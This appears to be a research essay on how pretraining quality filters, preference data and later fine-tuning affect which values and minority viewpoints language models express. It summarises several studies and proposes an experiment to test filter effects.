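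People's tastes may also drift toward whatever models show them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that, without real data, any item with a large enough head start can come to dominate and shift users' preferences toward it. With enough real data, the outcome no longer depends on the starting point. All these results come from mathematical models and small experiments. Nobody has measured how much of the web passes through such a loop, and people still add pages that no model wrote.

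### What preference data never offers

Preference labels can leave out a minority even if no filter removes raters. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that matched each country's population. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday chatbot requests. The researchers had curated three replies to express different values, and the fourth was a chatbot's ordinary answer.

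They scored the choices on two scales from a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. In every country, people's scores were spread around the middle. Some of that spread is due to chance, since each person saw only about 14 requests relevant to these scales.

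Twenty-one language models were far more alike than people were. Their English answers fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expression side, which contained only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted the other way in Hindi.

This limits what a rater can express. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and survival values 30% of the time. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, a rater with traditional values would find a suitable answer in about 150. The other 850 labels would contain no information about those values, however carefully the developer had chosen the raters.

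The researchers raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any. They then tested four common ways of adapting a model to people's preferences. None worked well with the original answers in PRISM, which came from 21 models, but all four improved with the new sets of answers. Zhang and colleagues used the prompting method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

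The GPT-4o judge matched the intended labels 80 to 91% of the time, so the exact coverage figures are uncertain. But such errors can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 15% and 60%.

### The missing experiment

None of this shows that quality filtering changes a model's values. Testing that directly would require training matching models with and without a quality filter and comparing their values. No such experiment appears to have been published.

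Several studies come close but measure something else:

- *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) trained models with and without quality and toxicity filters. Quality filtering made a model worse at identifying toxic text and, surprisingly, more likely to produce it.
- *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* trained models of up to eight billion parameters on the top-scoring 10% of pages, then tested language skills, reasoning, and global and local knowledge.
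- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed text about AI, which is a subject filter, and tested models for misaligned behavior and undesirable personality traits. Filtering added little once the training data included positive synthetic documents about AI.
- *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that methods such as further training on non-toxic text raised perplexity most on African American English and on text mentioning minority identities. It blames toxicity labels that treat such language as a sign of abuse.

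Ceron and colleagues compared support for eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, in training data and in the answers of models trained on it. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of models and datasets. But the four pretraining datasets also correlated with one another at an average of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well. That similarity also suggests that different filters have not changed the broad political direction of the data, although Ceron and colleagues did find differences in strength on some policies.

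The missing experiment could run as follows:

1. Pretrain several models on the unfiltered data, several on the filtered data, and several on a random-subset control.
2. Ask each model about a fixed list of positions, and measure its distance from the survey answers of several minorities. Ceron and colleagues put each statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each, because untuned models follow instructions poorly.
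3. Fine-tune a copy of every model on the same conversations and repeat the measurements.

The third step would show whether any difference between the filtered and random-subset models survives later training.

### Which views deserve room

Developers remove some views on purpose, and few people would want a filter to preserve every view. Ceron and colleagues point out that giving all opinions equal room could extend to defending Nazism, which may violate constitutions or human rights. An auditor can still measure the loss. The developer first marks which positions on the list the filter should remove, and the auditor reports coverage of the others separately. Any drop in coverage of those others is a side effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier found one such effect in word lists, which disproportionately removed mentions of women.

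Deliberate filtering can also remove text that the developer needs. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, toxicity filtering made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognizing it. A developer who wants a model to identify extremist arguments may therefore need to keep some pages that quote or analyze them.

A harder objection is that counting viewpoints, like counting topics or formats, doesn't show which ones deserve room. The claim that honey cures cancer counts as much as any other view. Even when only reasonable views are counted, people disagree about how a model should represent them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes a model that presents all reasonable answers, one whose answers match the proportions in a population, and one that can adopt a given perspective on request. The view that nobody should take honey would belong in every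 full answer under the first goal, but in 2% of answers under the second if 2% of people hold it.

The measures can make the choice of defensible positions explicit, but they can't settle which positions are defensible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* stresses that somebody proposed the positions on any list and somebody judged which were defensible. If the list leaves out the minority's position, coverage could be 100% both before and after a filter removes that position from the data. Auditors should therefore publish the list, who wrote it, and how they resolved disagreements.

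The unfiltered web isn't an ideal standard for comparison, since it overrepresents people who write a lot online. A fall in coverage after filtering therefore doesn't prove harm, but it is a reason to read the removed pages.

### Whether later training matters more

Developers may set a model's values after pretraining, in which case pretraining filters would hardly matter. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven models. They gave the models descriptions of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were close to neutral. After further training, six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted the most, from no clear preference about China to favoring it at odds of about 18 to 1. The general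 pattern is less certain because the other shifts were smaller and the study covered only seven models.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the values that models expressed during later training, using 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning on example conversations had the largest effect. Fine-tuning one Llama model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on standard preference data then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one preference method raised support for immigration by 53 points.

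These findings are good evidence that later training can override what a base model would say. But later training also involves preference-based filters. WildChat's answers come from GPT-3.5, which its developer had already trained toward neutral replies, and raters had little choice between values in the standard preference data. If fine-tuning matters most, auditors should measure viewpoints at that stage first.

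A reward model's values also depend partly on its pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models to score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", than those built on Google's Gemma, which gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way.

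The researchers then trained new reward models from both bases on the same preference data. The gap narrowed early in training, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons. With Qwen as the base, a gap remained even after 100,000. This shows that the base model's earlier training matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because Llama and Gemma differ in much besides their data filters.

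Bladon and Bent accept that their base models may hold preferences that multiple-choice questions don't bring out. Ceron and colleagues found such preferences in Olmo 3, whose base version leaned the same way on the eight policies as the later versions, but less strongly. Bhatia and colleagues did not test pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is the best evidence that pretraining filters have not erased minority values. This simple request made models express traditional values about four times as often, so the models had learned those values but left them out by default. But hundreds of millions of people hold traditional values, and even a heavily filtered crawl contains many pages that express them. A position defended on only a few dozen pages could disappear from the training data, and then no request could elicit it unless the model could infer it from related views.
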